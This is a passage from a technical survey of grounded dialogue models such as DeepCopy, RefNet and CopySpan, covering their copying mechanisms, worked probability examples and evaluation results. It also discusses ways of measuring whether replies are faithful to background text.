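CaKe and GLKS treat the background as one continuous text, while *DeepCopy* (Yavuz, Chao and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a set of separate facts. It uses ConvAI2, a dataset of about 11,000 chats between paid workers who each played an assigned character. The facts are the sentences describing the character, about five in all, such as "I have a pet parrot named Tasha".

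DeepCopy reads the last two turns of the conversation and each fact separately. At every step it computes attention weights over the words within each fact, a_k,i for word i of fact k, and uses them to summarise that fact. It then computes weights φ_k over the summaries, and separately computes weights d_i over the words of the conversation. A last number, γ, divides the copying between the conversation and the facts:

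P_copy(w) = γ · (sum of d_i where w occurs in the conversation) + (1 − γ) · (sum over facts k of φ_k · (sum of a_k,i where w occurs in fact k))

A switch like the pointer-generator's then mixes P_copy with the vocabulary probabilities. Suppose the switch gives generation a weight γ of 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for copying. If one fact has a φ of 0.7 and puts half its attention on "job", that fact contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 to the probability of "job". A word with 90% of the attention inside a fact whose φ is 0.05 gets only 0.036, so a strong match in the wrong fact has little effect. But DeepCopy recomputes φ at every word, so it can change facts in the middle of a sentence.

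The gains were smaller than on Holl-E. A pointer-generator that could copy only from the conversation had a BLEU of 3.25. Adding the single fact that shared the most words with the conversation gave 3.17, and DeepCopy reached 4.09. Three raters scored 100 replies for appropriateness from 1 to 5, and the three systems practically tied at 3.64, 3.60 and 3.67. The human replies got 4.40.

Yavuz and colleagues also tested a pointer-generator that was given the fact closest to the human's actual reply, a reply no deployed system could know. It scored 4.54 on BLEU and 3.83 on appropriateness, so even an ideal choice of fact would have left much of the gap between the model's replies and human ones.

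### When no passage fits

The weights in all three systems add up to 1, so some part of the background gets the highest weight even when none of it is relevant. The switch can still favour generated words, but then nothing ties the reply to the text.

In *Fact-based Dialogue Generation with Convergent and Divergent Decoding*, Tanaka and Lee (2020) treated a poor match as a reason to change the subject. Their system can use convergent decoding, which copies from the conversation and the facts, or divergent decoding, which copies from a list of "drift words". To make this list, the system picks out topic words from the conversation and the facts and finds the five words closest in meaning to each.

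A classifier reads the final states of the networks that encoded the conversation and the facts, and produces one number for the whole reply:

β = σ(w · [conversation ; facts] + b)

The probability of each word is then:

P(w) = λ_v P_vocab(w) + (1 − β) · [λ_c P_conv(w) + λ_f P_facts(w)] + β · [λ_c P_conv-drift(w) + λ_f P_facts-drift(w)]

The three λ weights add up to 1 and change at every word. A β near 0 means copying from the given texts, and a β near 1 means copying drift words. The switch loss trains β against a label β̂ that is either 0 or 1:

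L_switch = −β̂ log β − (1 − β̂) log(1 − β)

With β at 0.85, the loss is 0.16 if the label is 1 and 1.90 if it is 0. Tanaka and Lee say that β should be high when the facts don't match the conversation. But their rule sets the label to 1 when the output word is among the facts' topic words, which seems to be the reverse and may be a misprint. The classifier agreed with its labels 68.7% of the time on held-out data. A second added loss rewards copying whenever the human's next word occurs in a source the system can copy from.

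The training data, from the 2019 dialogue competition DSTC7, consisted of 1.7 million Reddit exchanges paired with text from web pages.

| System | BLEU | Distinct word pairs | Appropriate | Informative | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, conversation only | 1.84 | 39.89% | 1.017 | 0.713 | 1.300 |
| DeepCopy | 1.82 | 41.25% | 0.960 | 0.900 | 1.230 |
| Always convergent (β = 0) | 1.97 | 44.21% | 1.040 | 0.783 | 1.153 |
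| Always divergent (β = 1) | 1.02 | 58.88% | 1.020 | 0.876 | 1.100 |
| Learned switch | 1.69 | 53.63% | 1.243 | 1.100 | 1.310 |

Three students rated 100 replies from 0 to 2 for the last three columns. The system's BLEU is below the plain pointer-generator's, although Tanaka and Lee write that it beat every baseline on every measure. The students did favour the learned switch, and by more than they favoured either fixed setting.

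Those ratings measure how good the chat is, not how well it reports a text. In one test the conversation was about the rapper Nicki Minaj, who had been fired from about fifteen jobs. The classifier set β to 0.85, and the reply was "I love Kanye and Pitbull and her sister is pretty hot." Drift words are defined as words related to the text rather than words from it, so this way of handling a poor match produces unsupported content by design.

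A system meant to report what a document says should say so when the document has no answer, and should ask what the speaker means when a question is vague. For *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote 666 conversations over collections of documents, many with questions that the documents could not answer. Most of the 13 open-weight models tested did worse on those questions, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models often correctly replied that they didn't know. All the models did badly on vague questions because they tended to guess what the speaker meant and answer that.

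A relevant passage that contains an error is harder to handle than an irrelevant one. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the passages lacked the answer. With no relevant passage, they answered 3% of questions or fewer. When Setiawan put a wrong name, date or number into an otherwise relevant passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the error. Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures, but those that repeat the error are faithful to the supplied text. Selecting passages by relevance could not catch the error, because the altered passage is the most relevant one.

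### Where selection stops helping

Stronger models depend less on a separate selector. Li and Ouyang (2024), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, gave language models relevant sentences mixed with distracting ones in hundreds of proportions. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's replies had an F1 of 0.200 without any text, 0.251 with the full text, of which only 1.5% was relevant, and 0.276 with just the relevant sentence. The weaker Mistral 7B benefited much more from selection on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, where it scored 0.260 with no text, 0.151 with the full text and 0.627 with only the relevant sentences. Li and Ouyang suspect that researchers rarely publish experiments in which selection didn't help, which would make selection look more useful in the older literature than it is.

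Narrowing the text can also reduce errors. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), raters found factual errors in 68.2% of replies from a model without documents and in 7.9% to 21.5% of replies from models that could retrieve them. The best of these models made errors in 7.9% of its replies with five documents and 19.8% with twenty-five. But these figures don't count true statements that no document supports.

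Yavuz and colleagues had raters mark whether each reply stated a fact about the speaker and whether that fact came from the character description, which is closer to counting unsupported content.

| System | From the description | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| All facts, no copying | 5% | 42% |
| Copying, one fact chosen from the conversation | 36% | 37% |
| DeepCopy | 23% | 39% |
| Copying, one fact chosen from the human's reply | 55% | 18% |
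| Human replies | 49% | 27% |

Copying made replies draw on the description far more often, but DeepCopy invented facts almost as often as the system that couldn't copy. Near-perfect selection combined with copying halved the rate, which suggests that inventions partly fill the gap when a system lacks a suitable fact. Still, nearly one reply in five contained an invention. (Inventing is often reasonable in this dataset, because five sentences can't cover everything another person might ask.)

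CaKe, GLKS and DeepCopy all improve copying but still mix in words generated from a vocabulary, and those words can change the meaning of the copied ones. In one DeepCopy example, the character's description was "I walk dogs for a living" and the reply was "I have a dog for a living."

The same gap appears in much larger models. When Rosenthal and colleagues gave their 13 models the right passages instead of search results, faithfulness scores rose by only 0.01 to 0.06. The best model reached 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the benchmark's reference replies.

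## Copying whole spans

CaKe, GLKS and DeepCopy write one word at a time, so even after finding the right passage, they can drop the end of a quotation or insert a stray word in the middle. Moghe and colleagues ended their paper on Holl-E by calling for models that could copy a long sequence in one step, and a year later Meng and colleagues built RefNet to do this.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) had already used span copying for summarisation in *Sequential Copying Networks*. They found that 57.7% of the words in a large set of short news summaries came from the source sentence, and that words in copied runs of two or more accounted for 28.1%. Their decoder could copy a run in one step by pointing to its first and last words, though they capped runs at five words in training. RefNet copies much longer spans and takes the conversation into account when choosing them.

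### Reading the background against the conversation

As in the earlier systems, recurrent networks produce a list of numbers h_i for each background word and g_j for each conversation word. RefNet then gives each background word its own summary of the conversation. It uses the pointer-generator's attention formula with h_i in place of the decoder's state, which gives a weight α_ij for each conversation word:

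q_i = sum of α_ij g_j over all conversation words j

Another recurrent network processes the pairs [h_i ; q_i] in both directions and produces a final list, m_i, for each background word. This serves much the same purpose as CaKe's matching step.

At each step t of the reply, the decoder has a state s_t. Its attention weights over the conversation give a weighted average c_t, and its attention weights a_i over the background give a weighted average k_t of the m_i.

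### Three ways to continue

The pointer-generator's switch is a single number that divides the probability between generating and copying a word. RefNet's switch divides it three ways:

[P(r), P(g_p), P(g_c)] = softmax(W[s_t ; c_t ; k_t] + b)

P(r) is the probability of selecting a span, which Meng and colleagues call reference decoding. P(g_p) is the probability of generating a word from the vocabulary, and P(g_c) is the probability of copying a single word from the background. The three add up to 1. The two single-word routes combine just as they do in the pointer-generator:

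P(w) = P(g_p) · P_vocab(w) + P(g_c) · (sum of a_i over every position i where w occurs)

When RefNet writes a reply, it first adds the probabilities of generating a word and copying a word to get P(g). It outputs a span if P(r) ≥ P(g) and a single word otherwise. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, it outputs a span whenever P(r) is at least 0.5. RefNet therefore chooses outright between a span and a word, but it still blends generation and copying when choosing a word.

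The rule does not depend on how probable the best span is. If P(r) is 0.55, RefNet outputs a span even when its pointer distributions are so spread out that the most likely span has a probability of only 0.05.

### Two pointers

RefNet picks a span by pointing to its first word and then to its last. The first pointer builds a query from the decoder's state and the two averages, then scores every background word against it:

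o = W₁[s_t ; c_t ; k_t] + b₁

start(i) = softmax of vᵀ tanh(W_r m_i + U_r o + b_r) over all background words

The second pointer adds what the first one found to the query, and scores the words again with the same adjustable numbers:

z = sum of start(i) · m_i over all background words

o′ = W₂[o ; z] + b₂

end(j) = softmax of vᵀ tanh(W_r m_j + U_r o′ + b_r) over all background words

The probability of the span from word i to word j is the product of the two, and the switch scales it:

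P(span i to j) = P(r) · start(i) · end(j)

The second pointer receives z, a blend of all the possible starting points, so its weights don't depend on which start the program uses. Suppose a background gives a film's takings in North America and, a few words later, its takings worldwide, and each pointer splits its weight evenly between the two sums. The span from the start of the first sum to the end of the second then gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as either sum alone. The remaining 0.25 goes to a pair whose end comes before its start, which isn't a span. In practice the weight is often split much less evenly, but when two passages compete, multiplying the pointers' weights can produce a span that joins them.

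After writing a single word, the decoder updates its state from that word and the two averages. After copying a span, it runs the same update once for each word and continues from the last state, so the next generated word can follow on from the whole quotation. Zhou and colleagues had done the same, because otherwise the decoder's state would not reflect the copied words when it went on writing.

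*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a decoder that also has three modes but switches between them by rule. The decoder writes freely until it reaches the field that should contain a quotation. It must then pick one token that occurs in the input, and after that it can only write the next input token or close the quotation. It therefore sets the end of the span while copying, whereas RefNet sets it before copying starts.

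### The box-office reply, step by step

In the exchange about *Meet the Fockers*, RefNet replied "it made $279,167,575 at the box office". The software treats the dollar sign and number as two tokens. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Step | P(r) | P(g_p) | P(g_c) | Output | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | it | 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.186 |
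| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | made | 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | $ 279,167,575 | 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | at | 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | the | 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.565 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | box | 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.280 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | office | 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.560 |

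P(r) passes 0.5 only at step 3, where the first pointer puts 0.80 on the dollar sign and the second puts 0.90 on the number. If the second pointer also puts 0.04 on "film", three words later, the longer span "$ 279,167,575 awards ascap film" gets 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.027, so the decoder stops after the number. The words "box" and "office" come mostly from single-word copying, because both appear later in the background, in the name of an award.

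Copying a two-token span whole has little advantage over copying it word by word. In another of Meng and colleagues' examples, the other speaker said they liked James Bond's friend Jack Wade. RefNet replied "i loved the part where" and then copied a 19-token clause about Bond arriving in St. Petersburg and meeting Wade. A word-by-word decoder could have made an error at any of those 19 tokens. CaKe's reply in the same chat was "let them pout and go back to macgyver reruns."

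### Three losses

Training reduces the sum of three penalties, or losses.

- The **generation loss** treats every word of the human's reply as a single word, including the words inside a quotation. It is the negative logarithm of P(w).
- The **reference loss** applies only where the human's reply begins a marked span. It is the negative logarithm of P(r) · start(i) · end(j) for that span.
- The **switch loss** is the negative logarithm of P(r) where a marked span begins, and of P(g) everywhere else.

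At step 3 of the example, the reference loss is 0.49 and the switch loss is 0.16, but the generation loss is much larger. If the dollar sign has a vocabulary probability of 0.30 and an attention weight of 0.80, then P(w) is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.07, for a loss of 2.66. The generation loss penalises the model for relying on the span, even though that is the correct behaviour here.

The generation and reference losses therefore pull P(r) in opposite directions at the start of a quotation. Their sum is lowest when P(r) is 0.5, which is the threshold for choosing a span. Adding the switch loss raises the best value to about 0.67. The switch loss also discourages choosing a span where the human wrote ordinary words.

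This is arithmetic on the published formulas, and real training is more complicated, but it fits the results. When Meng and colleagues added the switch loss, the F1 score of the selected spans rose from 37.13 to 41.86. Scores for whole replies rose much less, BLEU from 28.96 to 30.33 and ROUGE-L from 36.02 to 36.70.

### The tests on Holl-E

Meng and colleagues ran their main tests on the 256-word mixed text. The baselines included CaKe and QANet, an extractor designed for answering questions about a passage. They also tested RefNet with only its span mode and with only its two single-word modes. The scores below compare each reply with a single reference.

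| System | F1 of the span | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | – | 13.65 | 30.77 | 18.72 | 25.67 |
| CaKe | – | 26.03 | 40.21 | 29.03 | 35.01 |
| BiDAF | 40.38 | 27.44 | 38.79 | 32.91 | 35.09 |
| QANet | 41.65 | 28.21 | 40.66 | 33.62 | 35.29 |
| RefNet, spans only | – | 26.73 | 38.03 | 29.06 | 34.11 |
| RefNet, words only | – | 26.01 | 39.86 | 28.34 | 35.03 |
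| RefNet | 41.86 | 30.33 | 42.11 | 31.35 | 36.70 |

RefNet beats both its words-only and its spans-only versions on every measure, so writing word by word and copying spans complement each other. But span copying explains only a small part of RefNet's lead over the pointer-generator. RefNet scored 11 ROUGE-L points higher than the pointer-generator, and the words-only version, which cannot copy spans, scored more than 9 points higher. Meng and colleagues attribute the words-only version's lead to the matching layer and a better starting state for the decoder. As with GLKS, most of the benefit came from matching the background against the conversation.

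RefNet also did better on long texts. In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues tested it on the 1,200-word background, where it scored 29.64 on ROUGE-L against the pointer-generator's 17.60, and 17.19 on BLEU against 8.28. Its ROUGE-L score was still more than 6 points lower than on the short text.

For the human test, three workers judged each system's replies to 500 test turns. This table shows how many replies at least two of the three approved.

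| System | Natural | Uses the background | Appropriate | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaKe | 264 | 115 | 153 | 231 |
| QANet | 63 | 225 | 213 | 128 |
| RefNet | 299 | 247 | 240 | 242 |

The extractor finds relevant material but sounds unnatural, while the word-by-word decoder sounds more natural but is worse at finding relevant material. RefNet does about as well as the better of the two in each column, which is the best evidence for combining them. Its lead over the better rival is modest, though. In a sample of 500 replies, the gap of 11 between RefNet and CaKe on human-likeness could easily be chance, but the gap of 236 between RefNet and QANet on naturalness is too large for that.

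### How far the lead holds up

RefNet outperforms the pointer-generator by a large margin. Meng and colleagues write that it does the same against the best existing models, but the comparison with stronger systems is closer. QANet beats RefNet by 2.27 points on ROUGE-2 and trails it by only 0.21 on F1. AKGCM, which first turns the background into a graph of linked facts, scored 30.84 on BLEU against RefNet's 30.33, though it had the advantage of pretrained word representations, which RefNet did not use. In Ren and colleagues' comparison on the short mixed text, CaKe and the first version of RefNet were practically level on ROUGE-L, at 36.01 and 36.17.

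The baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. Moghe and colleagues had used pretrained word vectors for BiDAF, which are lists of numbers that represent words, learned from a large body of other text. Meng and colleagues left them out so that all the models they ran would start from random numbers. This is fair between those models but probably hurts extractors trained on a dataset this small. On the same kind of text, Moghe and colleagues reported an F1 of 45.73 for BiDAF and a ROUGE-2 of 40.18, both well above anything in Meng and colleagues' table.

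Those figures are not directly comparable with RefNet's, because Moghe and colleagues scored the predicted span against a reference span, while Meng and colleagues scored BiDAF's span against the human's whole reply, which includes added words that no extractor could produce. RefNet might also have improved with pretrained vectors. Neither paper gives both systems pretrained vectors and scores them in the same way, so the claim that RefNet locates the right span better than a good extractor is unproven.

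The human ratings differ a good deal between the two tests. In the first version of the paper, at least two judges found RefNet natural in 248 cases and human-like in 299. In the published version, the figures were 299 for natural and 242 for human-like. BiDAF and QANet both return bare spans, but BiDAF counted as natural in 183 cases in the earlier test and QANet in 63 in the later one. The judges in the two tests evidently had different ideas of a natural reply, so it is safest to compare systems only within one test.

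Ren and colleagues' human evaluation of GLKS also included RefNet. RefNet used the background more often (244 cases to 199), but judges found GLKS's responses appropriate more often (219 to 180). Since GLKS copies one word at a time, the result suggests that choosing a good topic does more for relevance than copying whole spans.

None of these tests measured whether the background supported the reply. The closest criterion was whether a reply used some background information, and a reply that gave the wrong film's takings would meet it. The overlap scores don't measure support either. RefNet wrote nearly the same box-office reply in another chat about *Meet the Fockers*, "yeah, it made $ 279,167,575 . pretty good." In that chat's background, the words "box office" come right before the sum, so "it made" is clearly supported, whereas in the first chat the sum had no label and the same words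 were a guess. The copied span is identical in both replies and earns the same credit on every overlap measure.

### Where RefNet fails

RefNet sometimes selects spans such as "i" or "it", which carry no information, because its two pointers can point to the same common word. Meng and colleagues suggest making the decoder account for span length.

A more interesting failure occurs when RefNet combines generated and copied words. In the chat about the sequel to *Home Alone*, one speaker has just called Kevin's tricks on the hotel staff "too funny". RefNet found the right scene and copied it perfectly, but it began with generated words: "that it was so sad when he intends to access kevin 's room". The scene is a joke at the concierge's expense, so "so sad" fits neither the quotation nor the conversation. Ren and colleagues conclude that RefNet has trouble coordinating its two modes and is more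 likely to contradict itself. None of the three losses measures whether the generated words fit the span. The generation loss rewards openings that people wrote before similar quotations, but with so few examples the network seems to have learned the form "it was so … when" without learning which adjective belongs in it.

The practical limitation is that both the reference loss and the switch loss require a record of where each quotation begins and ends in the background. The workers who wrote the Holl-E conversations marked these spans as they wrote. Meng and colleagues used only Holl-E because other datasets lacked these marks, and they left training without them to future work. This would be a serious obstacle for a company with old customer-service chats and a manual, since nobody recorded which lines of the manual the staff were quoting.

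### Training without marked spans

Panthaplackel, Allamanis and Brockschmidt (2020), in *Copy That! Editing Sequences by Copying Spans*, avoided the problem in their work on a different task, making small corrections to text and computer code. At each step, their model, CopySpan, can generate any word in the vocabulary or copy any span of the input, and a single probability distribution covers all these actions.

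The difficulty is that many sequences of actions can produce the same output. In their example, the input is "a b c d e" and the output is "a b f d e". The decoder can produce "a b" in five ways: four by generating or copying each letter separately, and one by copying both at once. It has to generate "f", and it can produce "d e" in another five ways, so there are 25 ways to produce the whole output. Even if the decoder only copies, it can produce a ten-word quotation in 512 ways, because there are that many ways to split the quotation into spans.

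Marked spans settle which route to train. CopySpan instead adds up the probabilities of all of them and trains the total. Let R(k) be the probability of correctly writing everything after the first k words of the output. Then:

R(k) = sum of P(action) · R(k + length of the action), over all actions that produce the right next words

The program works backwards from the end of the output, so it computes each R(k) once without listing the routes. This works because the probability of what comes next depends only on the words already written, not on how the decoder produced them.

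Take the box-office reply at the point where the decoder has written "it made" and must produce the dollar sign and the number. Again the probabilities are invented. Once the dollar sign is there, only copying can supply the number, and say that has a probability of 0.80. From "it made", there are three routes:

- copy both tokens as one span: 0.30
- copy the dollar sign, then the number: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08
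- generate the dollar sign, then copy the number: 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

The total probability is 0.46, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 0.78. Without any manual annotation, training raises each route's probability in proportion to its share of the total, so the single span gets about 65% of the credit (0.30 out of 0.46).

The sum also favours long spans without an explicit rule. Every step lowers the probability of the sequence, because the model always assigns a little probability to wrong actions. If each correct action gets 0.9, copying a 20-word passage in one step has a probability of 0.9, while copying it word by word has a probability of 0.12. The model increases the sum fastest by learning to copy the passage in one step.

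Panthaplackel and colleagues compared this with two simpler training methods on the task of repairing faulty code. The figures show how often the model's first answer exactly matched the programmer's fix.

| Training | Up to 50 tokens | 50 to 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies single tokens only | 14.8% | 7.0% |
| Spans, always the longest match | 14.2% | 7.2% |
| Spans, any correct next action | 16.9% | 2.5% |
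| Spans, summing over all routes | 17.7% | 8.0% |

Of these methods, always training on the longest match is closest to training on marked spans, because both treat one route as right and the others as wrong. It did no better than copying single tokens. Accepting any correct next action worked on short code but collapsed on longer code. That decoder mostly copied one token at a time because training didn't reward it for taking fewer steps. With the sum, copied spans longer than one token averaged 9.6 tokens on the short code and 29.5 on the longer code.

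The gains from copying whole spans are modest and vary by task. On small edits to Wikipedia articles, CopySpan produced exactly the right text 78.1% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the version limited to single tokens. In correcting learners' grammar, CopySpan had a better combined score but lower precision (28.9% against 34.9%).

RefNet already updates its state word by word after a span, so the state is the same whichever route the decoder took. The same sum should therefore work for RefNet, and it would remove the need for marks. However, the sum would credit every occurrence of a phrase, while a mark identifies the one the person was quoting. In a chat about a film's takings, where the same number might appear as a year, a budget and a seat count, this could train the model to copy from the wrong place.

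CopySpan also takes a lot of computation on long inputs because it scores every possible span. A text of 256 words has 32,896 spans and a text of 1,200 words has 720,600, whereas RefNet's pointers need only two weights per word. The extra scores don't help CopySpan match starts with ends. It scores a span by adding a score for the first word to a score for the last, and exponentiating that sum gives a product of a start term and an end term, as in RefNet. Both models can therefore join the start of one passage to the end of a competing one.

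*Cascaded Span Extraction and Response Generation for Document-Grounded Dialog* (2021) describes a system that first selects a span of the document and passes only that span to a generator, because generators given the whole document struggled to stay accurate. In one experiment, the system used a similar sum over all possible spans, so that the reply could reflect the selector's uncertainty about the right passage. The generator still writes every word itself, so the system lacks the exact copying of RefNet and CopySpan.

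CopySpan was originally tested only on editing, where most of the output is already in the input. A conversational reply quotes a small part of a much longer text, so it is harder to find where to start copying. The method has not transferred well to current models. In an exact-copying test in *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), models with a CopySpan component exactly reproduced the requested text 32.06% of the time, compared with 51.85% for the same models without it.

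## How faithfulness in grounded conversation is measured

The human ratings and overlap scores for RefNet, CaKe and GLKS don't test whether the background supports what a reply asserts.

Counting the words a reply shares with the background, instead of with a human's reply, is still an unreliable measure of faithfulness. In *Q²*, Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) report a chat in which the system had to work from the sentence "During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine." It replied "in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine", which reverses the influence. Nine of the reply's ten words are in the sentence, for an F1 of 0.86. A faithful reply such as "Cooks in France borrowed a lot from Italy back then" would score 0 because it shares no words with the sentence.

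### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability of each of three relations between them. The premise may entail the hypothesis (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). The classifier is trained on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. To test whether a reply is faithful, researchers use the background as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis.

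A classifier used this way assigns one label to the whole reply, which works poorly for conversation. "I love that film! It came out in 2004" should be labelled neutral even if the background gives the date, because no background can entail the first sentence. The training pairs also concentrate on contradictions, while much unsupported content adds information without contradicting the background. Honovich and colleagues tested a classifier on 600 chatbot replies, half of them faithful and half unfaithful but chosen to read smoothly. It was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

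### Comparing answers to questions

Q² breaks the reply into smaller pieces before checking it:

1. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. A small language model writes a question to which each marked phrase is the answer.
3. A question-answering model answers each question from the reply itself, and the program drops the question if the answer differs from the marked phrase. It also drops questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your", in order to ignore opinions.
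4. The same model answers the remaining questions from the background, or reports that the background has no answer.
5. The program compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1 and a missing answer scores 0. Otherwise an entailment classifier compares them, with 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and the word-overlap F1 if it finds neither.

Q² generates questions from a reply and averages their scores. In one of Honovich and colleagues' examples, the background described the giant panda as "a conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the reply said that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The reply gave the answer "vulnerable species" and the background gave "conservation", so the score was 0. A word-overlap score would have rewarded the reply for "vulnerable species" because the phrase also appears in the background.

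With a cut-off of 0.5, Q² classified 77.3% of the 600 replies correctly. It caught 86.7% of the unfaithful replies, but it also rejected about a third of the faithful ones. Small talk causes some of these false alarms. When a system correctly said that purple lies between red and blue, but added that purple was its favourite colour, Q² generated the question "What is purple?" and marked the reply down because the background didn't give the answer "my favorite color". Pronouns that refer to earlier turns also cause trouble. About 20% of randomly chosen replies yielded no usable question, and for those Q² falls back on the entailment classifier.

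Q² is much better at ranking whole systems than at judging single replies, because averaging over hundreds of replies evens out the errors on individual ones. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems in which 5% to 25% of replies were unfaithful, and Q² put them in almost exactly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 against 0.31 for BLEU.

### Human judgements of attribution

Automatic measures have to be checked against human judgements. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a two-stage procedure for collecting them. An annotator first decides whether the reply is clear enough to interpret and, if it is, whether the source supports everything in it. The first stage removes replies such as "he did it in that one", which nobody could check. More than 90% of the conversational replies in the study passed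 the first stage.

Human judges don't always agree on how well the text supports a reply, even with careful instructions. When Dziri and colleagues audited training conversations in 2022, two linguists sorting replies by how well the text supported them reached an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while paid online workers reached 0.75. Human judgment is also slow and expensive, so most recent studies use it to validate an automatic checker and then rely on the checker.

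### Checkers that work claim by claim

The usual checker today is a large language model instructed to list the factual claims in a reply and mark each one as supported or unsupported by the supplied text. The score is the share of claims that are supported, so a reply with one unsupported claim out of four scores 0.75. Checking each claim separately handles replies that mix supported and unsupported claims, which entailment classifiers judge poorly, but the score depends heavily on what the instructions count as a claim.

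The checker in *RankJudge* (2026) accepts paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and ignores filler and hedges. It also skips negative claims unless the document contradicts them, so it would not check "the film never got a sequel" if the document didn't mention sequels. RefNet's reply about the takings of *Meet the Fockers* would probably pass, since it is reasonable to infer that an unlabelled sum is box-office takings.

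Another set of instructions, in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026), counts both the supplied text and the earlier conversation as support. This is sensible when the other speaker supplied the information, but it also means that if the system invents something and later repeats it, the repetition counts as faithful.

Some faithfulness checkers count only contradictions. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems that received medical passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness. On the same test, a system that received no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict.

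Answer length also affects faithfulness scores. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers scored higher than verbose ones, but the verbose answers scored higher once length was controlled for.

None of this shows whether a reply answers the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests long answers about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, checks this separately. Its judges first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the user's request, then accept the rest only if the document fully supports them. This is a good design because a model can't score well by copying an irrelevant paragraph. But each test is a single request, with no conversation before it.

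### Whether the measures agree with people

The largest test of these measures on dialogue is BEGIN, from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained four chat systems on each of three datasets and collected about 12,000 replies. Three people labelled each reply as fully supported, not fully supported, or generic ("Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic"). They judged 70% not fully supported. The researchers then ran eight kinds of automatic measure on the replies, including Q², entailment classifiers, and BLEU and ROUGE against the background.

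Supported replies scored higher on average, but the scores overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate the three labels, partly because the measures favoured copying. Dziri and colleagues sorted the replies by the average length of the runs they had copied from the background text. Unsupported replies that copied long runs scored higher, on average, than supported replies in new words. This held for every similarity and overlap measure and for Q², though Q² still separated supported from unsupported replies among the reworded ones. The classifiers also tended to pass unsupported replies that shared many words with the text.

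The best classifier reached an F1 of 46%, a score that combines how many replies of each label it found with how often it was right, averaged over the labels. Individual annotators matched the majority label more than 95% of the time. Results were worse with longer background texts. These texts averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia and over 200 in the other two datasets, where the similarity measures gave supported and unsupported replies almost the same scores.

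These classifiers are tiny by current standards, and their exact numbers are out of date. The bias still matters because these measures would overrate a copy-or-generate decoder whenever it copied long runs of text and joined them wrongly. It also matters when training uses a checker's score as a reward.

### What unfaithful training data teaches a decoder

In the 2022 audit, only 24.1% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were both supported and responsive to the other speaker. Another 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content, and 19.7% contained nothing supported. After GPT-2 was trained on this data, 66.0% of its replies contained nothing supported, more than three times the human rate. CTRL did better than the humans on Wizard of Wikipedia but not on the audit's other two datasets, which have longer texts. On those, 67.0% and 65.2% of its replies went beyond the text.

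For a copy-or-generate decoder, the effect follows from the pointer-generator's formula. If the human's next word is not in the background, copying cannot produce it, and its probability shrinks to p_gen · P_vocab(w). The training penalty is then:

−log p_gen − log P_vocab(w)

Raising p_gen always lowers this penalty. Going from 0.3 to 0.9, for example, cuts it by 1.10 for any word. In one conversation, a human who has an encyclopedia sentence about surfing is asked whether they surf, and their reply begins "I absolutely love to surf". Nearly all of those words are missing from the encyclopedia sentence, so the switch learns to generate where a faithful reply would use the text. This is an inference from the formula, because Dziri and colleagues did not test a copy-or-generate decoder. The effect should be weaker on Holl-E, where the replies are mostly quotations.

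In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) corrected the data instead of the model. They trained ten online workers to rewrite unfaithful replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, and the workers changed 84.7% of the informed speaker's replies. In the surfing chat, the new reply explains that a bot can't surf, then describes what surfers do. In a check of 500 replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original data.

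The researchers then trained the same model, Google's T5, on each version and had three people judge 200 replies from each. The share of replies with unsupported content fell from 55.8% to 23.2%, and ratings for cooperating with the other speaker rose from 2.97 to 3.63 out of 4. Changing only the training data had more effect than most changes to the decoder, which is strong evidence that models learn much of their habit of adding unsupported content from people.

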